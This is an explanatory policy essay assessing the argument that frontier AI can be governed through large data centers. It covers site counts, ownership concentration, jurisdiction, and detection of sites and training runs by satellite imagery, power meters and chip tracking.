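# Pilz and Heim's "Compute at Scale" and the case for governing AI through data centers

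## What the report says and the argument built on it

*Compute at Scale* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, surveys the data center industry for people who work on AI policy. It describes how companies build, power and cool the facilities that hold large numbers of computers, who owns them, where they are and what limits their growth. Later papers cite it to support a stronger claim from compute governance, the field concerned with steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power ("compute"). The claim is that the most capable AI systems can only be developed in large data centers, which are few, hard to hide and run by a small number of companies. If so, data centers are a chokepoint, a stage that AI development must pass through and that few parties control, so a rule applied there affects all AI development.

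### Inside a data center

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer hardware at scale. Its basic unit is the server, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Servers sit in racks, which supply them with electricity and a network connection. Servers for AI also contain AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic of machine learning. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, draws up to 700 watts and gives off that energy as heat.

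Much of the rest of the building is there to supply electricity and remove heat. Power arrives from the grid at high voltage, and large sites have their own substations to convert it. Batteries cover the first minutes of an outage, then diesel generators take over. Chillers, cooling towers or outside air keep the server rooms at 18 to 27°C. By Pilz and Heim's figures, the hardware uses about 70 to 90 percent of the electricity, and cooling uses most of the rest. Fiber-optic cables connect the servers to one another and the site to the internet. Fences, cameras, biometric scanners and round-the-clock guards keep strangers out.

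Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, by splitting a single enormous calculation across thousands of chips. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout, so they need very fast links. An industry expert told Pilz that the networking equipment for an AI cluster can cost almost as much as the hardware it connects. Distance adds to the cost of communication, so developers put the chips side by side in a compute cluster, a set of closely networked machines. One data center may hold several clusters. A cluster for frontier training can need 20 megawatts (MW), about as much as 20,000 American households and more than an ordinary office building has available.

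One company may own a data center's building, another may own the computers in it, and a third may use them. Suppose Microsoft brings its Azure cloud service to a new country by renting a hall from Equinix, the largest colocation company. A colocation company owns the building and runs its power and cooling, while its customers install their own hardware. A startup then rents a thousand of Microsoft's chips over the internet to train a model. Microsoft owns the hardware and operates the cloud service, so it is the compute provider, the company that rents out computing power. The startup is the user, and probably doesn't know where the machines are. These differences matter to a regulator because Equinix has the street address and the power bill, Microsoft knows the customer and the hours of chip time, and only the startup knows for certain what model it is training. Sometimes one company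 fills every role, as when Google DeepMind trains on Google's own machines.

### A survey with a modest claim

The survey is dated July 2023, and Pilz and Heim posted it to the preprint server arXiv that November. Pilz did the research, mentored by Heim, who led work on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in Oxford. The staff profile *Konstantin Pilz* at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists an earlier post at GovAI studying the governance of AI hardware.

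Pilz spent about 400 hours on the report, half of them writing. He spoke to industry experts, attended an industry conference in March 2023 and drew on an unfinished 200-hour study by the consultant William Hodkins. The data are public and mostly cover the US and Europe, and Pilz warns that the findings probably do not fully apply to China. The main estimates, including the estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW, have 70 percent confidence intervals.

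Public sources mainly cover smaller companies and colocation. Little is public about "enterprise" data centers, which a company owns and runs for its own hardware, but Pilz's impression was that most large AI clusters are in them. If so, the survey has the least information about the facilities most relevant to frontier AI.

Pilz and Heim give a six-step rationale for studying data centers in the first place:

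1. AI systems need compute, and better hardware has arguably been the main driver of recent progress.
2. Data centers hold hardware in bulk and make it efficient to use, and developers train and run large models almost exclusively in them.
3. This makes data centers a central link in the supply chain, between the chip industry and the people who train and deploy models.
4. Data centers offer a measure of compute, and with it a way to estimate and monitor what different actors are capable of.
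5. Because the training of large models is the process of most concern for AI safety, governing data centers could contribute to responsible use of AI.
6. AI cannot spread widely unless the industry grows, so forecasts of that growth help to show how fast the AI market could expand.

Only the fifth step concerns governance, and it relies on the central role of data centers in training. That role isn't enough to make them a chokepoint. Electricity is just as necessary for training, but a rule on electricity would affect every household and shop. For data centers to be different, few of them would have to be big enough and few companies would have to control them, but the six steps include neither claim.

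Pilz and Heim write cautiously that data centers "may present an opportunity for monitoring and regulating AI development and deployment". *Compute at Scale* supplies facts that can be used to argue that data centers are a chokepoint for governing AI, but it does not make that argument at any length. Pilz and Heim refer readers instead to a companion piece, "An assessment of data center infrastructure's role in AI governance", which they say builds on the survey and comments on the role data centers may play in mitigating risks from advanced AI.

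### From megawatts to chips

Companies hardly ever publish the computing performance of what they have installed, so Pilz and Heim use power capacity as a stand-in. Nvidia's DGX H100 server contains eight H100s and has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts (kW). For a 20 MW site, the typical new data center of 2023, the sum is:

20,000 kW ÷ 10.2 kW × 8 ≈ 15,700 H100s

This calculation assumes that all the power goes to the servers, but cooling and power conversion also use some. The industry measures this overhead with power usage effectiveness, the total power a site consumes divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Pilz and Heim assume a value of 1.2 when they estimate running costs. The same value here leaves about 16,700 kW for servers, enough for roughly 13,000 chips, and storage and network switches would reduce that number slightly. At the 2023 price of about $325,000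 per server, the servers holding those 13,000 chips would cost about $530 million, while the building and its supporting systems cost $100–200 million.

The conversion is rough because newer chips do more work per watt, owners do not always fill the space they have, and a stated capacity may include cooling or spare supply. The conversion also assumes that the site contains only AI servers, which was rarely true in 2023. A figure in megawatts is therefore better read as a ceiling on how many H100s a site could run than as an estimate of how many it has. A 20 MW site is also small now. Grimm writes in *Compute für alle*, a newsletter essay on Europe's AI infrastructure, that Amazon's Project Rainier already has 750 MW online. At the same rate, including overhead, that would run about 490,000 H100s.

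### The case for governing compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues, including Pilz, supplied much of the theory a few months later in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They begin with the importance of compute. The amount developers used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years, and performance on the training task improved predictably with more compute.

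They then explain why a government would want to monitor the development of AI models as well as their use. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips. Copies are easy to move and can be stolen, and a pathogen designed with a model can do damage far from the machine that produced the design. A regulator who waits for deployment may therefore be too late. Training needs far more hardware in one place. Sastry and colleagues think compute is the most feasible training input to track, because of four properties.

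Compute is *detectable* because large clusters draw a lot of power, and their sites need permits and a large grid connection. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 MW by the conversion above, before counting storage and cooling. Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, and a chip busy with one person's job cannot do another's, whereas anyone can easily copy data and algorithms once they are public. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Research talent is much harder to measure. Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and Nvidia has more than 90 percent of the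 market for data center GPUs, the main type of AI chip.

These are properties of chips, though, and they only partly apply to data centers. Excludability applies because the company that controls the building or the cloud service can cut off access. Concentration is weaker, and TSMC's dominance in chip fabrication is not evidence of how many companies run data centers. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a short restatement of the case, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) find the tightest concentration in chip design, chip fabrication and fabrication equipment, and describe compute provision as "also significantly concentrated".

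Sastry and colleagues extend their argument from chips to data centers in one sentence. Citing *Compute at Scale*, they write that regulators could reach a significant fraction of frontier compute because it sits in a "relatively small number of data centers". But *Compute at Scale* counts all large data centers, whatever their purpose, and Pilz and Heim add that probably only a small fraction of them host considerable AI clusters. This supports the claim that the relevant sites are few, but it also makes them harder to find, since a government would need to know which of the several hundred to look at.

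### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, shift the attention from buildings to companies, and say that they mean the legal entities that own and operate data centers more than the physical locations. Governments know about frontier AI largely from what AI companies choose to report, and those companies have growing incentives to obscure it. Heim and colleagues would therefore enlist compute providers as a check, much as anti-money-laundering law enlists banks. They give providers four roles and judge how far each was technically feasible in 2024:

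| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, not against expert and well-funded ones |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on who used how much compute | High, since providers already collect such data, for billing among other things |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether they run what they say they run | Likely for identity, total compute and the detection of large training runs; impossible for finer details without seeing code or data |
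| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | High for whole accounts; impossible for individual models without seeing code or data |

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a model with more than a certain amount of compute. A customer uses more than that amount in total but says it trained several small models. The provider checks this explanation against its usage records and, if they don't match, flags the case for investigation or suspends the account. Heim made the same point about enforcement to Rob Wiblin in the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He called the cloud "another choke point" because a provider can cut off a remote customer at any time, while a chip that has left the country is much harder to control. Heim wanted something like a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips.

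The scheme works least well where the provider and the developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues insist that a firm should not escape the rules by labeling its compute as internal. But a company that verifies its own training runs is still reporting on itself, and several leading developers own their data centers.

### Premises and conclusion

Assembled from these works, the argument runs as follows:

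1. Developing a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute.
2. That compute has to sit in large data centers.
3. Few data centers are suitable.
4. Governments can identify them.
5. A small number of companies control them.
6. Those companies, or an inspector, can learn enough about what the machines are doing to know when a rule applies.

*Conclusion:* rules on large data centers and the companies that run them can reach most frontier AI development.

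The argument concludes that governing AI through data centers is feasible. Whether governments should do it is a separate question, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

AI's need for compute and large sites depends on the state of the technology. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some specialized systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Heim and colleagues say that training requires chips in one place "with current technologies", and Sastry and colleagues concede that spreading training over many data centers would make it harder to detect.

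The other four premises (few, identifiable, concentrated, informative about use) can be checked in more ordinary ways, by counting buildings and owners, searching for sites from outside, and testing what a provider can see. One of these premises can also be false while another is true. For example, three companies might own thousands of suitable sites, or a government might have mapped every large data center and still not know which ones train AI.

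Pilz and Heim ran into this last problem themselves. AI clusters and general-purpose clusters sit in similar buildings and use comparable servers, so they are hard to tell apart without knowing which chips are inside. Pilz and Heim thought it infeasible to separate the AI part of the industry from the rest, so they surveyed all of it.

A cloud provider can see more of what its chips are doing than an outsider can, but not in detail. Heim pointed out to Wiblin that Netflix can run its service on Amazon's cloud, even though Amazon sells a competing service, because Amazon has no insight into what Netflix is computing. A provider does know how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, which Heim thought "gets you a long way". Internet traffic is another clue, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the outside world,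 while one that is training a model mostly reads from storage in the same building.

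## How many large data centers there are and who runs them

### The 2023 estimate

Pilz and Heim found it surprisingly difficult to work out how many large data centers exist, mainly because most of the largest are enterprise sites. Pilz therefore began with sites above 100 MW and built up a total from what four American technology companies publish about their own:

| Step | Basis | Sites |
|---|---|---|
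| Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Company lists (17 + 24 + 29 + 14) | 84 |
| Those above 100 MW | Assumed to be 80 percent | 67 |
| China | Assumed to have half as many | about 33 more |
| Apple, Oracle, colocation firms and others | Scattered reports | about 40 more |
| Total | | about 140 |

Only the figure of 84 comes from published lists, and Pilz had to guess which categories in Amazon's and Microsoft's lists meant the largest sites. The additions for China and for everyone else are judgments, which make up just over half of the total of 140. His evidence that the largest sites exceed 100 MW came from experts, press reports on individual projects and a calculation for Meta. Meta reported adding 6,400 MW of renewable power to the grid. Wind and solar plants produce about a third of their maximum on average, so this averages roughly 124 MW for each of Meta's 17 American sites. Pilz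 treated that as a lower bound, since Meta probably buys most of its electricity from existing plants.

Pilz gives a 70 percent confidence interval of 110 to 225. The upper end matches a check he made against the industry's total electricity use of about 45,000 MW. He thought it unlikely that sites above 100 MW used more than half of this, or 22,500 MW. If the average such site has a capacity of 200 MW and runs at half load, it draws 100 MW, so there are probably fewer than 225 of them. This check also depends on guesses, and assuming an average capacity of 150 MW would raise the limit to 300. About a third of the 45,000 MW was used for cryptocurrency mining, and excluding it from the original calculation lowers the limit to 150, only just above the main estimate.

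Pilz estimated that there are about 400 sites between 10 and 100 MW, with an interval of 225 to 1,100. He based this on the estimate for larger sites without showing the steps, and an industry expert confirmed only the order of magnitude. He estimated the number of all data centers above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. One commercial directory listed about 2,200 colocation sites and another more than 8,500. If colocation makes up 40 percent of all data centers, the totals would be about 5,500 and 21,250. Pilz expected these directories to omit many data centers in China and many small ones that companies run for themselves.

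The headline range of 335 to 1,325 large data centers comes from adding the low ends of two intervals (110 + 225) and the high ends (225 + 1,100). Pilz and Heim label the result a 70 percent interval, but that is correct only if the errors in the two counts are perfectly correlated. If the errors are independent, both counts are unlikely to be very low or very high at once, so a 70 percent interval for the sum should be narrower. The difference is small here because nearly all the uncertainty is about the smaller sites. Combining the errors as independent, using the usual root-sum-of-squares rule, gives roughly 360 to 1,250.

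The weak inputs are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Still, governments could list and inspect even 1,325 sites between them, while 30,000 would be much harder.

### Counting AI sites

A count of sites with many AI chips is more useful for AI governance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has been compiling a list of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the list in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By December 2026 it covered 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing equipment and 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. Much of the increase reflects wider coverage, so it is a poor guide to how fast companies are building.

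Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its list of 99 sites covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. A regulator with authority over all 99 sites would therefore reach about half of all AI compute. If the missing sites were as large as the listed ones, there would be about 215 in total. The real number is probably higher, because Epoch generally looks for the biggest sites first and says it may miss many below 100 MW. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where permits are easier to find. Epoch also groups buildings less than about 10 km apart into one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner, so the 99 sites contain considerably more than 99 buildings.

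The share of data centers suitable for frontier training has probably shrunk. In 2023, Pilz and Heim thought a site of 10 to 100 MW was the most likely host for an AI cluster. The largest site on Epoch's list, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has 1,246 MW for computing equipment alone, and the five largest sites have 28 percent of the total power of the 99 listed. If frontier developers keep needing the largest sites, a regulator has fewer places to watch. But a model that needed a frontier cluster in 2023 could now be trained at many more sites, so a rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would have to cover more sites each year.

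Developers can also combine sites. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a follow-up that Heim also co-wrote, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies toward splitting training runs across several locations. They note reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were trained this way. A developer that can do this no longer needs one exceptionally large site, but it still needs several large ones.

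### The 40 percent forecast

Pilz and Heim predicted that global data center capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40 percent a year, even if demand for AI rose very rapidly. Spare grid capacity was running out in several regions, and a delay in any of the many specialized parts a data center needs can hold up the project. They describe this part of their report as more speculative than the rest.

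AI hardware has grown much faster than that. Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, each with AI chips and at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. Among the top systems, performance doubled every nine months, while power needs and hardware costs doubled about every year. The leading system in March 2025, the first Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW. Pilz and colleagues projected from the trend that the largest system would need 1 GW in June 2027, but Colossus 2 passed that level in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power for a single site has recently doubled every ten months, and the record computing capacity every seven months.

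But these are records for individual sites, and the 40 percent forecast was for the whole industry. Testing it requires total electricity use at both dates, excluding cryptocurrency mining. The 45 GW figure in *Compute at Scale* is about 30 GW without mining. For late 2026, Epoch's 99 sites can draw 20.4 GW and typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, or about 14 GW. Adjusting for Epoch's 46 percent coverage gives about 31 GW for AI worldwide. If everything else still uses 30 GW, the industry now uses about 60 GW, twice the earlier figure. Growth of 40 percent a year since mid-2023 would have produced about 94 GW.

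This estimate is crude because it counts the AI hardware of 2023 twice and assumes that other computing has not grown. Even so, if Epoch covers only 30 percent of AI compute, the low end of its interval, the total is about 78 GW and the forecast still holds.

The forecast is a poor guide to how fast AI compute can grow. AI made up a small share of the industry in 2023, so it could grow several times over without changing the total much. Chips have also become more efficient. In the leading systems that Pilz and colleagues studied, performance per watt rose 34 percent a year. At that rate, a 40 percent increase in power over one year would provide almost 90 percent more computing.

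### Who owns the hardware

The 2023 report had no ownership figures for AI compute, so Pilz and Heim reported shares of two broader markets. In cloud services, Amazon had 34 percent, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 11 percent. Colocation was much more fragmented. Even Equinix had only 11 percent, and most firms had less than 1 percent. Neither market is a good stand-in for AI compute. The cloud figures cover everything from web hosting to data storage, and they leave out Meta, which trains large models on its own hardware but has no cloud business.

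Pilz and colleagues classified the owners of AI supercomputers. Companies held less than 40 percent of total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell to about 15 percent. The sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, but the shift is large, and the true corporate share may be higher because governments publish more about their systems. They chose not to give shares for individual companies. Their data included about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so a ranking would have partly reflected which companies publicize their hardware.

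Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google and others have delivered, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' reports. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, the equivalent of some five million H100s, mostly in its own TPU chips.

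This is good evidence for the premise that a few companies control most of the relevant hardware, and better than anything in the 2023 report. It is less clear that those five companies control the sites that matter most. Epoch AI lists these as the largest, all in the United States:

| Data center | Chip owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
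| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the performance of one Nvidia H100. The biggest site belongs to SpaceX, which is not one of the five companies. A rule written for the major cloud companies would not cover that site, but a rule based on site size would.

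AI developers also don't always own the data centers they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they train on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The outside check that Heim and colleagues proposed is therefore possible for these two developers, but it is largely missing for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions, which presumably work mostly on their parent companies' hardware. This division is changing, as Meta has signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

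Epoch's ownership data also have gaps. They leave out chips smuggled into China, do not record where any chip is, and put a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other", the group a regulator would know least about.

### Where the hardware is

Pilz and colleagues found about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of March 2025. They consider these shares fairly reliable because they could check them against other data. They are less sure about earlier years. China's share seemed to reach about 40 percent in early 2022, but this may only reflect which systems they happened to find.

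China is also where Pilz and Heim had the least information, and newer work has filled some of the gaps. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They estimated that it has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from about 1.1 million to almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so by its figures Horinger has 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

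The gap in power is smaller. Horinger has almost 14 percent of Colossus 2's power for computing equipment, but Huawei's chips are less efficient, so Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much performance from each megawatt. Megawatts are therefore a particularly poor measure for comparing Chinese sites with American ones, and a threshold based on power capacity would treat very different amounts of compute as equal.

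Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. It has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents and is projected to reach 388,000 in 2027. Epoch thinks the site's chips may belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but is not sure.

Few other countries have much to regulate. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, surveyed six large American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023. They recorded which of the providers' 187 "regions", or local groups of data centers, let customers rent Nvidia's main AI chips. Only 39 countries had any region, and 30 had one with these chips. China had 27 regions with the chips, the United States had 22 and the rest of the world had 52.

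China's apparent lead is in the number of regions, since the survey did not count chips, and most Chinese regions offered a chip model from 2017. Of the nine regions worldwide that offered the H100, then the newest model, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. The survey also left out Google's TPUs and private clusters like Meta's. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought American regions also had more chips of each type, so counting chips would probably widen the American lead.

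### Location or nationality

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a government is best placed to impose rules on hardware inside its borders, because other states can contest laws that reach abroad. This is the territorial principle in international law. By this standard, the United States could regulate most AI compute, China much of the rest, and most countries almost none.

A second basis is nationality, since states can regulate their own companies' conduct abroad. If Amazon runs a data center in Germany, German authorities can enter the building or have its power cut off. American authorities can order Amazon to hand over usage records or suspend a customer without visiting the site. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to provide data stored in other countries.

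In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched for data center projects in 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned ones outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment value, which Richardson and colleagues use as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of the total value, though this figure is probably too low because China publishes so little information.

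A country that pays for local data centers to gain independence may still depend on a foreign operator, and American rules could apply to hardware that left the United States long ago. How much control this gives the operator's home government in practice is uncertain. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim authority over the same site, and that the outcome depends on their power to enforce their claims, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Location probably matters more when the host and home governments are in open conflict, since the host can seize the building. Otherwise, the home government may get more useful information, because the operator has the customer records.

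The 48 percent figure should be treated with some caution because the researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had "sovereign compute projects", a question that favors projects with government backing and press coverage. They also counted a company as an operator if it ran either the building or the cloud service, so their list includes both Amazon and Equinix, although Equinix probably knows far less than Amazon about its customers' computing.

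Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which account for 36 percent of the value. The American share of value could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of the unidentified operators are American, to 84 percent, if all of them are. For the projects without an identified operator, a government would first have to find out which company to send its order to.

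## Whether data centers and their workloads can be detected

A government needs to know that a data center exists before it can send the operator an order, and it needs to know what the data center is doing before it can apply most rules. Within its own borders, it can get this information mostly through paperwork, by requiring companies to register large sites and by using records that utilities and planning offices already hold. Detection from outside matters more when the operator or the host government doesn't cooperate, as might happen under an international agreement.

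### Finding a site by its cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building is a rough guide to how much computing goes on inside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a site can be before this equipment stops standing out. They compared three sizes and used Pilz and Heim's counts as the pool of data centers that an investigator would have to consider:

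| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Somewhere in between |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

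These figures assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Actual H100s need somewhat more, while newer chips need less for the same performance.

A 10 MW data center is conspicuous because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, but they use enough power to justify cooling towers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers next to a small building is suspicious. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive outside. A constant 10 MW electrical load is also unusual, while millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 0.1 MW site.

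The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence that it can't detect small sites, because a classifier that found half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail.

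A search of a whole country also needs a very low false-alarm rate. If the program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, investigators would have to pick out a few hundred real sites from about 10,000 false ones.

Researchers start with leads and use images to check them. Epoch AI looks for sites in news reports, rumors and existing databases, and expects to miss sites too obscure to appear in these sources, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that images are better for following construction than for discovering sites or monitoring them once they are running. In April 2025, for example, the developer of a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete,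 but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

Images are less useful for measuring what is inside a data center. Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is hard to learn the number of chips, their type or their power use from images. An estimate based on the visible cooling equipment at the first Colossus data center gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. Such an estimate is accurate enough to identify a very large site, but not to tell whether the site is just above or below a legal threshold.

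### Telling what a site is doing

Finding a site and estimating its size may not reveal who uses it. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its directory entry *Google Omaha* that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW for computing equipment, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Even a confirmed user could be training a new model, running existing ones for customers (inference), or both.

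Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to distinguish training from inference with a power meter outside the operator's control. During training, power use follows a regular cycle because the chips work in step. They all calculate at once, then exchange results before the next round. Power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. In inference, requests arrive and finish at different times, so the changes in individual chips' power use don't add up to a regular cycle.

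The rhythm of a real training run drifts, since each round has to wait for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. Their program divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame, using the logarithm of its power relative to the median. It then picks one frequency per frame to get the highest possible score:

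score = (total strength of the chosen frequencies − total size of the jumps between them) ÷ 36

A rhythm loses one point for each jump of 1/16 of a cycle per second in its frequency. A slowly drifting rhythm scores well because it is strong and needs few jumps. Random fluctuations are strong at different frequencies in each frame, so following them loses too many points. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

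Companies keep power measurements of whole facilities private, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 recordings of a site with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place, adding small training jobs to the background of both. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of the inference recordings, the program detected every training run when the rhythm of its power use was steady and 96 percent of runs when the rhythm drifted most. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 percent at one reading a second, and a monthly electricity bill could not be used to detect training at all.

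A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for routine monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so 500 sites would produce 1,440 false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining the results of successive periods and raising an alarm only when the accumulated evidence is strong. They set the combined test's false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent per site, however long the monitoring lasts. If a regulator started a new test every day to catch runs that begin later, 500 sites would produce one false alarm every two days.

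Repeating the test would clear most of these alarms if they were due to chance. It would not clear alarms caused by harmless work that has a real rhythm, such as running a model on a large batch of documents. The test also can't show whether a training run is big enough to break a rule. An alarm therefore justifies asking the operator for an explanation, but it is poor grounds for a penalty.

The accuracy figures also depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They cite a 2026 experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, who distinguished training from other work on real hardware with 97 percent accuracy. That experiment used a probe on the power cables of a single chip, taking readings about a million times as often as a practical site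 meter. It is evidence that training has a recognizable power signature, but it does not show that a meter outside the building can detect it.

Deliberate concealment makes data centers harder to find and their use harder to monitor. In the simulations, however, even the most effective disguise failed within a day in 87 percent of runs and almost doubled the compute needed for training.

### Tracking chips instead

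In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that an international agreement should focus on tracking AI chips from the factory onward rather than on buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could matter if it worked together with others, but it needs only about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart cite Pilz and Heim's estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW to show how many existing sites could hold such a cluster.

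They add that most data centers have no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that no state would readily open to inspectors. Inspectors who did get in would be looking for AI chips and checking what the chips were doing. It might therefore be simpler to track the chips from the start, since fewer than 20 factories make them.

The point about data centers without AI chips is weaker than it was. Scher and Thiergart relied on a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to non-AI computing. By the rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures, AI now uses about half of that power. Most buildings probably still have few or no AI chips, but a regulator who starts with the largest sites will waste fewer visits than in 2024.

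The argument from size is harder to answer, and it gets stronger as the threshold falls. A proposed treaty on superintelligence would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which nobody could find from outside.

Tracking chips has a gap too, because companies have already sold millions of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have an identified corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for 200 clusters of 5,000 chips each. Even a complete registry of chips and their owners would not show what any chip was computing. To find that out, someone has to take measurements or inspect records where the chip is installed, usually a data center.

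*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two approaches could fit together by dividing the task into checking how known sites are used and making sure there are no hidden ones. Both parts have to work, because a violator will choose the easier one to evade. Suppose inspectors catch 95 percent of undeclared training at known sites but find only 30 percent of hidden sites. A violator would use a hidden site, so the system would catch only about 30 percent of violations.

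Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways, or "layers", of doing both parts:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- power meters and other physical sensors
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They would use satellite images, inspections of suspected sites and simple tests that separate training from inference only as supplements, because these methods can't reliably detect either data centers or their workloads. To look for hidden sites, they would check the location and ownership of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. This works even if the chips are spread over many small buildings.

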